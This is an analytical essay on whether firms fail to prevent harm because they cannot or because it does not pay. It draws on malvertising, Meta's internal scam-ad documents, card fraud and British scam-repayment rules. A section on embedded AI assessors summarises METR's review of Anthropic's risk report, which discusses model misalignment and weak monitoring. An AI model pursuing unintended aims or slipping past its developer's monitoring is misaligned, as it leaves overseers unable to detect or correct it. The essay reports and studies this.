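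Yahoo's case is ambiguous. Around the New Year of 2014, its ad network delivered malware to visitors, mostly in Europe. McCain said criminals had hacked into the network, but Stamos said malicious advertisements had got past Yahoo's controls. He added that Yahoo removed them immediately and fixed the vulnerabilities it found, and that users with up-to-date Java were safe. The repair shows that Yahoo could fix those vulnerabilities once it knew of them, but not that it could have found them earlier. The size of the harm is also uncertain. McCain spoke of about 27,000 infected computers in all, but Zarras and colleagues give 27,000 infections an hour for an attack that lasted several days. Both figures appear to rest on an assumed infection rate of 9 percent.

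Better detection was possible. Li and colleagues built a detector, MadTracer, that examined the sequence of sites an advertisement came through rather than its content. Criminals can scramble their code more easily than they can disguise a path through several suspicious domains in a row. MadTracer found 15 times as many cases as Safe Browsing and Microsoft's Forefront combined. Those two products were not the networks' own filters, so the ratio does not measure how much the networks could have improved. But every case MadTracer found on a live website had already got past any filters the networks had.

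MadTracer also had a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. Salem said that Google scanned billions of advertisements a day. At that rate, a network would wrongly flag about a million of every billion legitimate advertisements. It would either lose the income from them or pay people to check them, so even a technical improvement of this size leaves open who is willing to pay.

### Dividing the record between the two explanations

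The technical explanation works best when a new, well-disguised campaign first appears on a network that is trying to stop malware. Google had a reputation to protect and said it had more than 400 full-time security experts, but criminals still got malware onto YouTube through its advertisements in February 2014. Google might have tried harder if it had borne more of the loss, but it would still not have detected every disguised campaign.

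Websites that left the sandbox setting off could have turned it on, and networks could have rejected the advertisements they carried from domains on several blacklists, at least where the listings came first. Incentives are the more likely reason they did not, although ignorance may explain some cases, particularly at small websites.

Scans done before approval could not catch advertisements that criminals changed afterward. Criminals could make these changes only because the networks let advertisers deliver advertisements from their own servers. McCain said that the companies chose this arrangement because it would have cost them more to send out the files themselves. The scanner's failure was a capability failure, but the choice of delivery system may have been an incentive failure. McCain did not say how much more the alternative would have cost, so it is unclear from the hearing whether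 it would have been worth the money.

None of this shows how any particular network weighed the cost of a better filter, though internal documents later showed how Meta did so for scam advertisements. It also does not settle who should bear the loss under the law. McCain's complaint suggests that it should be the party best able to prevent the harm, but that party may be hard to identify in a chain of six companies.

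### Malvertising in 2025 and 2026

Criminals are still finding new ways to hide malware. ThaiCERT's *SourTrade Campaign Uses Malvertising to Trick Browsers into Assembling Malicious Files* (2026) describes an operation that has targeted small investors and cryptocurrency users since late 2024. The victim's browser assembles the malware from pieces, so no complete malware file crosses the network and security products that inspect files in transit have little to detect.

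The companies' defences have grown as well. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, over 99 percent of them before anyone saw them, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. That was up from 5.1 billion in 2024 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads*, 2026). Over the same period, PPC Land reports, the number of advertiser accounts Google suspended fell from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. It is hard to learn much about malware from these totals, because they cover everything from trademark disputes to alcohol and would rise if criminals tried more often. The 99 percent figure also covers only advertisements that Google eventually caught.

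Identity checks are more informative. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* states that 98 percent of the ads Australians saw in 2025 came from verified advertisers. So a network can verify nearly all of its advertisers, much as Spiezle had said. Salem's objection still stands, because a criminal with a convincing company may pass the check.

Websites have some financial incentive to be careful about the ads they carry. Help Net Security's *That attractive online ad might be a malware trap* reports that sites with tighter control over their ad supply tend to earn more from ads, though well-run sites might earn more anyway.

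The broadest recent measurement is Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026), which covers more than a trillion ad impressions in 2025 and classes one in 133 as dangerous or highly disruptive. Confiant sells ad filtering, so it benefits from alarm about the problem. Its figure is close to the 1 percent that Zarras and colleagues found, but the two studies counted different things, so they can't be compared to establish a trend. Confiant also reports its highest rate of security violations yet. It says this rate is still comparable with earlier ones, which is difficult to accept because it added new categories of threat to the count in 2025.

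Among 13 large platforms that sell ad space for websites, the worst had a rate of security violations 300 times that of the best. Confiant attributes the gap to the platforms' decisions, arguing that they all faced the same threats. But Confiant also says in the same document that criminals move to wherever they meet the least resistance. If so, the platforms did not face the same volume of attacks. As with the networks in 2014, some of the gap probably reflects the criminals' choices.

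Confiant's better evidence concerns individual campaigns that ran on several platforms at once. Some platforms reacted quickly, while others let the same campaign run for much longer, although Confiant says the warning signs were clear and the information was available to all of them. This comparison holds the attack roughly constant and measures how long each platform took to respond after the disguise had failed. A slow platform might still have lacked the staff to act, but it could hardly claim that nobody knew how to recognise the campaign.

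## Evidence from inside the company

Confiant could see that some advertising platforms let a campaign run long after others had stopped it, but not why. A company's own records can help explain this, because staff write down what they know about a harm, which fixes they have tested, what each would cost and why managers turned it down. Some records also include estimates of how much of the harm the company will have to pay for.

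One of the largest public sets of such records concerns scam advertisements at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2025 Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written over the previous four years. The articles won the reporters a Pulitzer Prize and are reproduced on the Pulitzer website. Scam advertisements work by persuading people to send money for a fake investment or product, so they need no malware.

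Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected in internal documents that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They put the revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements alone at about $7 billion a year. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a better one. He also said the documents presented a selective view.

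That complaint deserves some weight, because somebody chose which documents to pass on, and safety staff who want a bigger budget have a reason to make the problem sound large. But Meta's published replies mostly dispute what the documents mean, not whether they are genuine.

### What Meta was willing to lose

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, the company banned advertisers only if that probability was at least 95 percent. Likely scammers below the threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions, a charge staff called a "penalty bid".

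How well the software can tell fraudsters from honest businesses is a question of capability, but where to set the threshold is a choice. Suppose that 100 advertisers each have a score of 90 percent and that the scores are accurate. Ninety of them are fraudsters, and Meta bans none. If L is the loss from leaving one fraudster in place and B is the loss from banning one honest advertiser, a ban is worthwhile when

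p × L > (1 − p) × B,

where p is the probability of fraud. A threshold of 0.95 is right if B is 19 times L. Meta feels B directly, as lost business, while most of L falls on the people who are cheated, so one would expect it to set the threshold higher than its users would like. The ratio of 19 is only a rough guide, though, because Meta's alternative to a ban was often a penalty bid and not inaction.

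Stone said that penalty bids were meant to reduce scams by making suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed a decline in scam reports and a "slight" decline in total advertising revenue. If so, the scheme was not a way to profit from fraud overall, although the higher prices recovered some of the lost income.

Uncertainty is a poorer explanation for how Meta treated repeat offenders. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. It is hard to see why fraud by a big spender would be so much more difficult to recognise, even though a detector may make the same mistake repeatedly about an unusual business.

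According to another document, from February 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge noted that this allowance had to cover honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as scams. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

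In November 2024, staff estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. Even if the team made no mistakes, its $135 million limit would cover less than 4 percent of that. Other parts of Meta also removed advertisements, so the limit did not cap everything the company did about scams, but it seems to have stopped this team from doing more.

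According to the same November document, the $3.5 billion in revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Elsewhere, staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. The November document also recorded a decision by Meta's leaders to act only when regulation was imminent, though Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta did plan to lower the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

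For Meta, the revenue it would lose by blocking scams is a cost of precaution like any other. Most of that revenue is not a cost to society, because scammers pay for their advertisements with money they take from their victims. A precaution can therefore look far too expensive to the company and still be well worth taking for society.

The documents also help show when Meta's inability to catch scams began. In 2022, staff noted a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, and the company classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem. By 2023 it had told safety staff to limit their use of its computers, which it wanted for virtual reality and AI. Some scams that Meta's software could not catch in 2023 may have got through because of these choices, much as X's moderators had no detector for the images that Grok had just made.

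Meta's handling of complaints was worse. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. Stone said that the company had since greatly expanded its staff working on scam advertising, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much this fall means when the company fails to act on so many valid reports. People who get no answer may stop reporting.

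### The China team

China blocks Meta's apps but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These advertisers brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Staff calculated that about 19 percent of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up an anti-fraud team, and during the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9 percent.

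Meta then asked the team to pause its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive), according to a late 2024 document reported by Reuters. It disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, banned advertisements were back to about 16 percent of Meta's revenue from China.

Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. He added that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

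Whoever made the decision, the sequence is strong evidence that Meta could do better than 16 percent. The share fell when Meta put in more effort and rose after it stopped, and the technology and the criminals can hardly have changed much within a year. Some of the rise might have happened anyway as scammers adapted, and the share of revenue doesn't measure the number of victims. Still, 9 percent was achievable with the methods available in 2024. At that year's revenue, the difference between 9 and 16 percent is about $1.3 billion of banned advertising a year.

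Part of the remaining 9 percent may have been a capability failure, because nothing in the episode shows that the team could have cut the share to 1 percent.

In February 2025, Meta managers wrote that the company would no longer try to bring Chinese advertisements up to the standard of the rest of the world, and would only hold China's share of global harm steady. Stone said the company wanted to concentrate on the highest-risk harms worldwide. In May, staff found that 800 accounts had produced $28 million of prohibited advertising in a single month, most of it through accounts protected by Meta's big Chinese partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish those partners, another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta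 had removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta's software often took down an ordinary advertisement as soon as it flagged it, but a flagged advertisement from one of the 11 top agencies stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which might take days or never happen. Horwitz tested the system by openly telling resellers that he wanted to run banned advertisements. Using agency accounts, he promised returns of 10 percent a week to more than 20,000 people. When he had run an early test without an agency, Meta's systems had shut his advertising down immediately.

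This was only one reporter's test, but it separates detecting a scam from acting on it. Meta had a legitimate reason to be careful, since software also flags honest advertisements by mistake. But it could have been just as careful and done less harm by suspending the advertisements during the review.

Propellerfish, a consulting firm Meta hired, found that the top agencies shared accounts with so many smaller ones that Meta could not police the system closely. It also described fake documents and stolen accounts that would make any check harder. These problems limited what Meta could do, but they came partly from its own choice, because Meta had set up the reseller system and paid the agencies a commission of about 10 percent. Advertising networks similarly created some of their own difficulty when they let strangers use their own servers to deliver advertisements.

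### Advertiser verification

*Advertiser verification* means checking the identity of everyone who buys an advertisement. Without it, a scammer whom Meta has banned can come back under a new name. Meta has verified buyers of American political advertisements since 2018, and staff wrote in November 2024 that verification was widely understood to reduce the risk of scams. The documents indicate that Meta could introduce it in under six weeks in any country where the company operates. It is therefore hard to argue that Meta did not know how to verify advertisers.

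Cost was the obstacle to verifying all of Meta's advertisers. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, reports that Meta estimated verification would cost about $2 billion and that blocking advertisers who remained unverified would lose it up to 4.8 percent of total revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8 percent is about $7.9 billion a year, so the lost revenue was a much larger worry than the cost of the checks. Staff also feared losing income from a paid badge, which cost some businesses up to $349.99 a month.

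Meta's documents include no direct assessment of whether verification was worth its cost to society, but a rough calculation is possible. Scammers would not pay Meta $7 billion a year unless they took at least that much from victims. Meta's tests found that verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29 percent. If losses fell in proportion, victims would save about $2 billion a year, which matches the estimated cost of the checks.

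That probably greatly underestimates the benefit, since scammers have other expenses and presumably make a profit. But 29 percent was the best result, and the calculation ignores honest advertisers who would give up rather than prove their identity. Verification seems likely to have been worthwhile, though the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that Meta could have introduced it.

Meta's staff also calculated that possible rules in Europe and Britain making the company liable for users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Verifying advertisers worldwide would cost a similar amount, about $9.9 billion in the first year, though it would not prevent all those losses. By Meta's own figures, then, making the company pay for more of the harm could plausibly change its decision about verification.

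Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more powerful tools. He also said that Meta had turned down one outside supplier, which charged at least $20 per advertiser, because of its slow process, not its price. The documents do not fully explain Meta's decision either. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, then postponed and later cancelled the announcement. One document records that leadership had changed its mind, but gives no reason.

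In March 2026, Meta announced that it would expand verification to raise verified advertisers' share of its advertising revenue from 70 percent to 90 percent by the end of the year (Meta, 2026). The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The expansion came only after the leak, so it does not show what Meta would have done without public pressure.

### Taiwan's threat of fines

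In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring social media companies to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators in the following months. In 2024 they demanded that it verify every advertiser, and threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

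Meta had said shortly before that it needed more time, but its compliance shows that it could verify advertisers in Taiwan once the penalty was large enough. The fines Taiwan actually imposed in 2025 were small, about $590,000 for four violations, compared with the $342 million a year in rule-breaking advertisements that Meta estimated it had been selling there.

The rule's effect on the number of scams is less clear. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96 percent and advertisements impersonating people by 94 percent. Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 percent in the places that required it, mainly Taiwan and Singapore. Neither the ministry nor Meta explained the difference, but it probably has several causes.

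The ministry counted only investment and impersonation scams, while Meta seems to have counted every kind, so their figures could both be correct. For example, if investment and impersonation scams made up 30 percent of the total (an invented figure) and fell by 95 percent while the rest stayed the same, the total would fall by 28.5 percent. The ministry's figure also covers a year in which it scanned advertisements with its own AI system, opened a portal for citizens' complaints and worked with private companies. Meta tried to measure the immediate effect of verification alone. The ministry had an interest in showing that its policy worked, and Meta's figure comes from internal analysis that it did not publish.

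More importantly, neither figure measures the effect outside Taiwan. Many scammers buy advertising for several countries at once. When verification stopped an advertisement from running in Taiwan, Meta's algorithms showed it more often in the other countries the buyer had chosen. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted", and that the harm would move in the same way. Meta thus recovered much of the revenue it would otherwise have lost.

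A regulator who looked only at Taiwan would therefore overestimate the global benefit. Meta's staff recognised this and wrote that verification would only move scams elsewhere unless it applied everywhere. That is a fair argument against relying on rules in single countries, but not a good one against verification, because Meta could have applied it everywhere without waiting for a law.

### The searches that Japanese regulators ran

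Meta's Ad Library is a searchable database of the advertisements on its platforms. In 2024 Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching the library for scams. Meta feared that Japan would make advertiser verification compulsory, so staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used in such searches. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. After some months they could go days without finding one. A prominent legislator told the press that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not require universal verification.

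Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Those scams did stop. But suppose the regulators' usual searches find 100 of 1,000 scam advertisements. If staff delete those 100, the regulators see none, although the total has fallen by only 10 percent. According to the documents, staff wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and called what they were managing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

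Meta later made keyword lists for other countries and added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators. Another tactic in the playbook was to offer voluntary verification a year before a law was likely, then ask for time to see how it worked. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

The ratchet effect would lead a company to hide how much it can improve, but in Japan Meta exaggerated how much it had improved. Either tactic can delay a tougher demand. If regulators had used the same searches to judge whether a new penalty was working, they might have taken the cleaner results as proof that Meta was now preventing scams, when it had mainly learned which searches they ran. Regulators can guard against this by changing their searches without notice or by sampling the advertisements that real users see.

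### Meta in court

Meta has made the "could not" argument most explicitly in *Calise v. Meta*, which two Facebook users brought in 2021 after buying from advertisers on the site. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, the American law that broadly protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the claim that Meta had broken its contract with users. In September 2025 the judge let that claim go forward but dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn users. In his view, Courthouse News reports, Meta could be liable if it acted in bad faith and intentionally allowed scam content to continue.

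Meta has appealed. The users argue that it "has the capacity" to keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's answer that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content". The China team halved the share of banned advertising without stopping it all. So although surely no platform with billions of users could stop every scam, that is little evidence of whether Meta could have done more. Meta's argument, however, concerns what it promised, which matters more in a contract case than what it was able to do.

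Several other cases have failed for reasons unrelated to capability. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that in 2026 a federal judge dismissed two suits over nearly $30 million in investors' losses because federal securities law barred the state-law claims. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports the dismissal of another suit, in which the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the advertisements.

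Government lawyers have made that allegation. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scams. The state relies on the Reuters documents and also alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. Similarly, in Horwitz's test, Meta's software had offered to rewrite his advertisement with a promise of "steady weekly income". Santa Clara County in California and the Consumer Federation of America had sued Meta earlier in the year. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the federation is contesting Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230.

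The greatest financial threat comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had failed to take reasonable and effective measures against scam advertisements, even though its own risk reports had identified the problem for four years. The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

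If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. That revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine is over $12 billion, while Meta's staff had expected $1 billion in penalties. These cases may also bring out more records, since courts and regulators can demand them, and records obtained that way would be less open to the objection that a leaker chose them.

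### Assessors inside AI companies

Someone leaked the Meta documents, but two AI developers have begun to give outsiders access by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

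OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as well as METR. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is generous, because a bank examiner's access rests on law, whereas these assessors depend on an agreement with the company they are examining. The right to publish without a veto is still valuable, because it prevents the company from suppressing a bad report outright. A redaction can hide the detail that would explain a failure, but readers can allow for one if they know something is missing. A narrow scope may be a greater problem, since it can keep an assessor from finding the evidence at all.

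To tell a capability failure from an incentive failure at an AI company, an assessor needs to see budgets, launch decisions and proposals that managers rejected, as well as the models. At Meta, for example, the most revealing documents concerned lost revenue, expected fines and negotiations with governments. An assessor who studied only Meta's scam detectors would have learned how well they worked, but perhaps not that managers had limited how much revenue the team could give up.

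METR has shown how private evidence can change an assessment. In October 2026 it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training could be relied on. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

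METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about the safeguards, though roughly right about the overall risk.

METR's finding does not show whether Anthropic could have monitored its models better with more staff and computing power. It would help to have the kind of record that exists for Meta's China team, which shows that the company tried a stronger measure, saw it work and then gave it up. Anthropic let METR publish such criticism, which is some evidence of good faith but little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to an expensive fix.

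### Rules on incidents and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act also forbids them to retaliate against employees working on such risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

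California's act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Millions of sexualised images or small frauds would not normally qualify. The public also learns little from the incident reports, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

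The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to one person's health and violations of fundamental rights. Developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Since then, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the act.

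An incident report to a regulator mainly covers what went wrong. It doesn't have to include a fix that the company tested and rejected a year earlier, or what that fix would have cost. An employee is more likely to reveal this, but California's new protection is for staff who work on safety. A financial analyst who came across a limit like Meta's 0.15 percent would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected legal violations, and refusing to pay for a useful precaution is not always illegal.

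## What happens when the incentive changes

Outside observers rarely see internal records like Meta's, but they can sometimes learn nearly as much from a *natural experiment*, a change in law or circumstance that alters one factor for some parties and so reveals its effect. They look for a date when a party began to pay for a harm, or when someone began monitoring it, while the technology stayed roughly the same. If the harm then falls quickly, the party that now pays or feels watched could probably have reduced it earlier. Taiwan's threat to fine Meta was one such experiment.

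The test can mislead in some well-known ways. The technology may have improved over the same months, the harm may have moved somewhere nobody measures, or the company may have withdrawn a feature without repairing it.

### Cash machines and the burden of proof

The oldest example in security economics is a comparison between countries. Anderson reports, from an earlier survey of cash-machine fraud, that when an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks therefore bore most of the loss from fraud, while banks in the other three countries bore very little.

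American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered much less fraud. Anderson thinks this is because they spent the money more effectively. A bank that doesn't bear the losses from fraud may still buy plenty of security equipment, but it has little reason to find out whether the equipment works. Spending is therefore a poor measure of effort, so an AI developer's safety budget or headcount is weak evidence of how hard it is trying to prevent harm.

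Anderson gives no amounts, and the four countries surely differed in more than their rules of evidence. But banks that rejected most complaints presumably recorded many real frauds as customers' mistakes, so the true gap may have been wider than it looked. Anderson also writes that epidemics of fraud eventually ended the European banks' complacency, which suggests they could do better once they had a reason to, but he doesn't report how far fraud then fell.

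### American card fraud after October 2015

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code for each purchase. Many countries moved to chip cards in the 2000s, often because their governments required it, so the technology was well proven before the United States adopted it.

Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, describes how the American card networks changed who paid for in-person fraud. Until 1 October 2015, the issuing bank was generally liable. From that date, the shop was liable if the customer had a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it. If both the bank and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid.

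The networks had announced the change in 2011 and 2012, so shops had at least three years' notice. Yet chip payments made up only 3.2 percent of in-person card spending in 2015, and 26.4 percent in 2016 (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). Some of the early delay was reasonable, because chip cards and chip terminals are each of little use until the other is common.

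| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud (online, telephone, mail) | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

In-person fraud fell by 21 percent in a year, but remote fraud rose by 35 percent and the total went up. Part of the rise came from growth in online shopping. If remote fraud had stayed at $15.45 per $10,000, it would have been about $3.8 billion in 2016. The actual figure was about $0.8 billion higher, and in-person fraud fell by almost exactly that amount.

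This looks very much like criminals moving from shops to websites, but Gerdes and colleagues also point to more sophisticated online crime and warn against inferring much from two years of data. Britain had already seen a similar pattern. Moore and Anderson report that after British banks began checking PINs instead of signatures, in-person retail fraud declined while remote fraud and fraud at foreign cash machines rose sharply. The banks had expected much smaller losses from remote fraud, and many then gave customers card readers that checked PINs.

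The longer record is stranger. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, Hayashi finds, counterfeit fraud on debit cards fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then climbed back to $9.10 in 2021. On the smaller networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, it rose from $3.20 to $4.40 and then dropped to $1.70. An observer who stopped looking in 2017 would have been wrong about both. (These figures come from the larger debit-card banks, and Hayashi had to assume that their customers split their spending between shops and websites as everyone else's did.)

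One possible reason for the rebound is that criminals put copied data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, which makes the terminal fall back on the stripe. But much lower rates than $9 were possible with the technology. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud in 2021 was about 10 cents per $10,000.

For lost and stolen cards, the new rule put the loss on the wrong party. Most other countries paired the chip with a PIN, while the big American networks asked only for a signature and dropped that in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on those networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. Raising one party's share of the loss shows only what that party can do about it, and a shop can buy a chip terminal but can't make Visa require a PIN. By 2021, shops bore $7.90 of in-person fraud per $10,000 on these networks, while card issuers bore only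 $4.30.

### Compulsory repayment in Britain

In an *authorised push payment* scam, a criminal tricks people into sending money themselves, such as for a fake investment. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code on repaying victims. In 2023, its members returned 68 percent of the losses, while most firms outside it returned about 17 percent.

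Since October 2024, payment firms have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it split the cost equally. This split was the bigger change, because firms that held criminals' accounts had generally paid nothing before.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule for most such payments, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The evaluation compares April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule, excluding the months in between, when firms were preparing. After adjusting for a summer peak, it finds that the value of these scams fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

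Receiving firms' share of the loss jumped from almost nothing to as much as half. The combined figure for all firms obscures this jump, because it rose only from 54 to 65 percent, which seems a small increase for such a large response.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. Its best evidence is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut them by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some did not improve. Firms with extreme results tend to move back towards the average anyway, so the rule probably didn't cause the whole difference.

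The interviews make the incentive explanation more convincing. One firm outside the voluntary code said that its chief executive had led a review of its controls because of the new liability, which it called "the main driver behind the investment". It bought new detection models, held back risky payments and watched incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that had already been repaying victims were more likely to describe refining controls they already had. The first firm could probably have installed similar controls a few years earlier.

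Better technology is a weak alternative explanation. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. The largest banks, with about 90 percent of transactions, introduced this check from 2020, before regulators extended it to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. Criminals' tools were also improving, and Frontier thinks scams would have grown without the rule.

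A more worrying possibility is that scams moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from payments abroad, which are exempt, had been stable for several years but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase is more than half of the fall in domestic losses. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which are also exempt, rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that growth had begun by the middle of 2023, and Frontier's main figures already include many of these payments.

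It is also too early to judge investment scams, which victims may take 18 months to report. Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance, a trade body, dates each scam by when the bank closes the claim. It reported an increase in 2025, probably in part because it was still counting thefts from before the rule. The PSR also notes this difference in dating.

Repayment figures vary for a similar reason. The PSR (2026) reports that firms had returned 88 percent of losses, or £316 million, by the end of March 2026. That percentage leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible, whereas Frontier's 65 percent includes them.

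Payment firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on prevention and administration, so the £73 million reduction leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. If we allow £18 million for scams not yet reported and attribute the whole rise in payments abroad to the rule, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive, because these figures leave out the growth in scams it would have expected without the rule. The British results are good evidence that firms could have prevented more fraud, but much weaker evidence that society gained a lot from the extra prevention.

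The PSR had also tried publicity, publishing figures from October 2023 on how the largest banking groups handled these scams. Frontier Economics found that firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with one another, and found no clear evidence that customers left the poor performers. Having to pay seems to have changed these firms' behavior much more than being ranked did.

Under the rule, social networks and telephone companies pay nothing, though many scams reach their victims through them. The PSR plans to publish data on which platforms the criminals use, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

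### Publicity and software patches

Publicity may work better on software companies. A researcher who finds a security flaw can tell only the vendor or publish it. Publication alerts customers and attackers, so delay hurts the vendor more, but the flaw and the vendor's engineers stay the same. If the vendor then patches faster, some of the earlier delay was a choice.

According to Anderson and Moore, Arora and colleagues showed that vendors respond faster after public disclosure. Attacks increased at first, but reported vulnerabilities declined over time.

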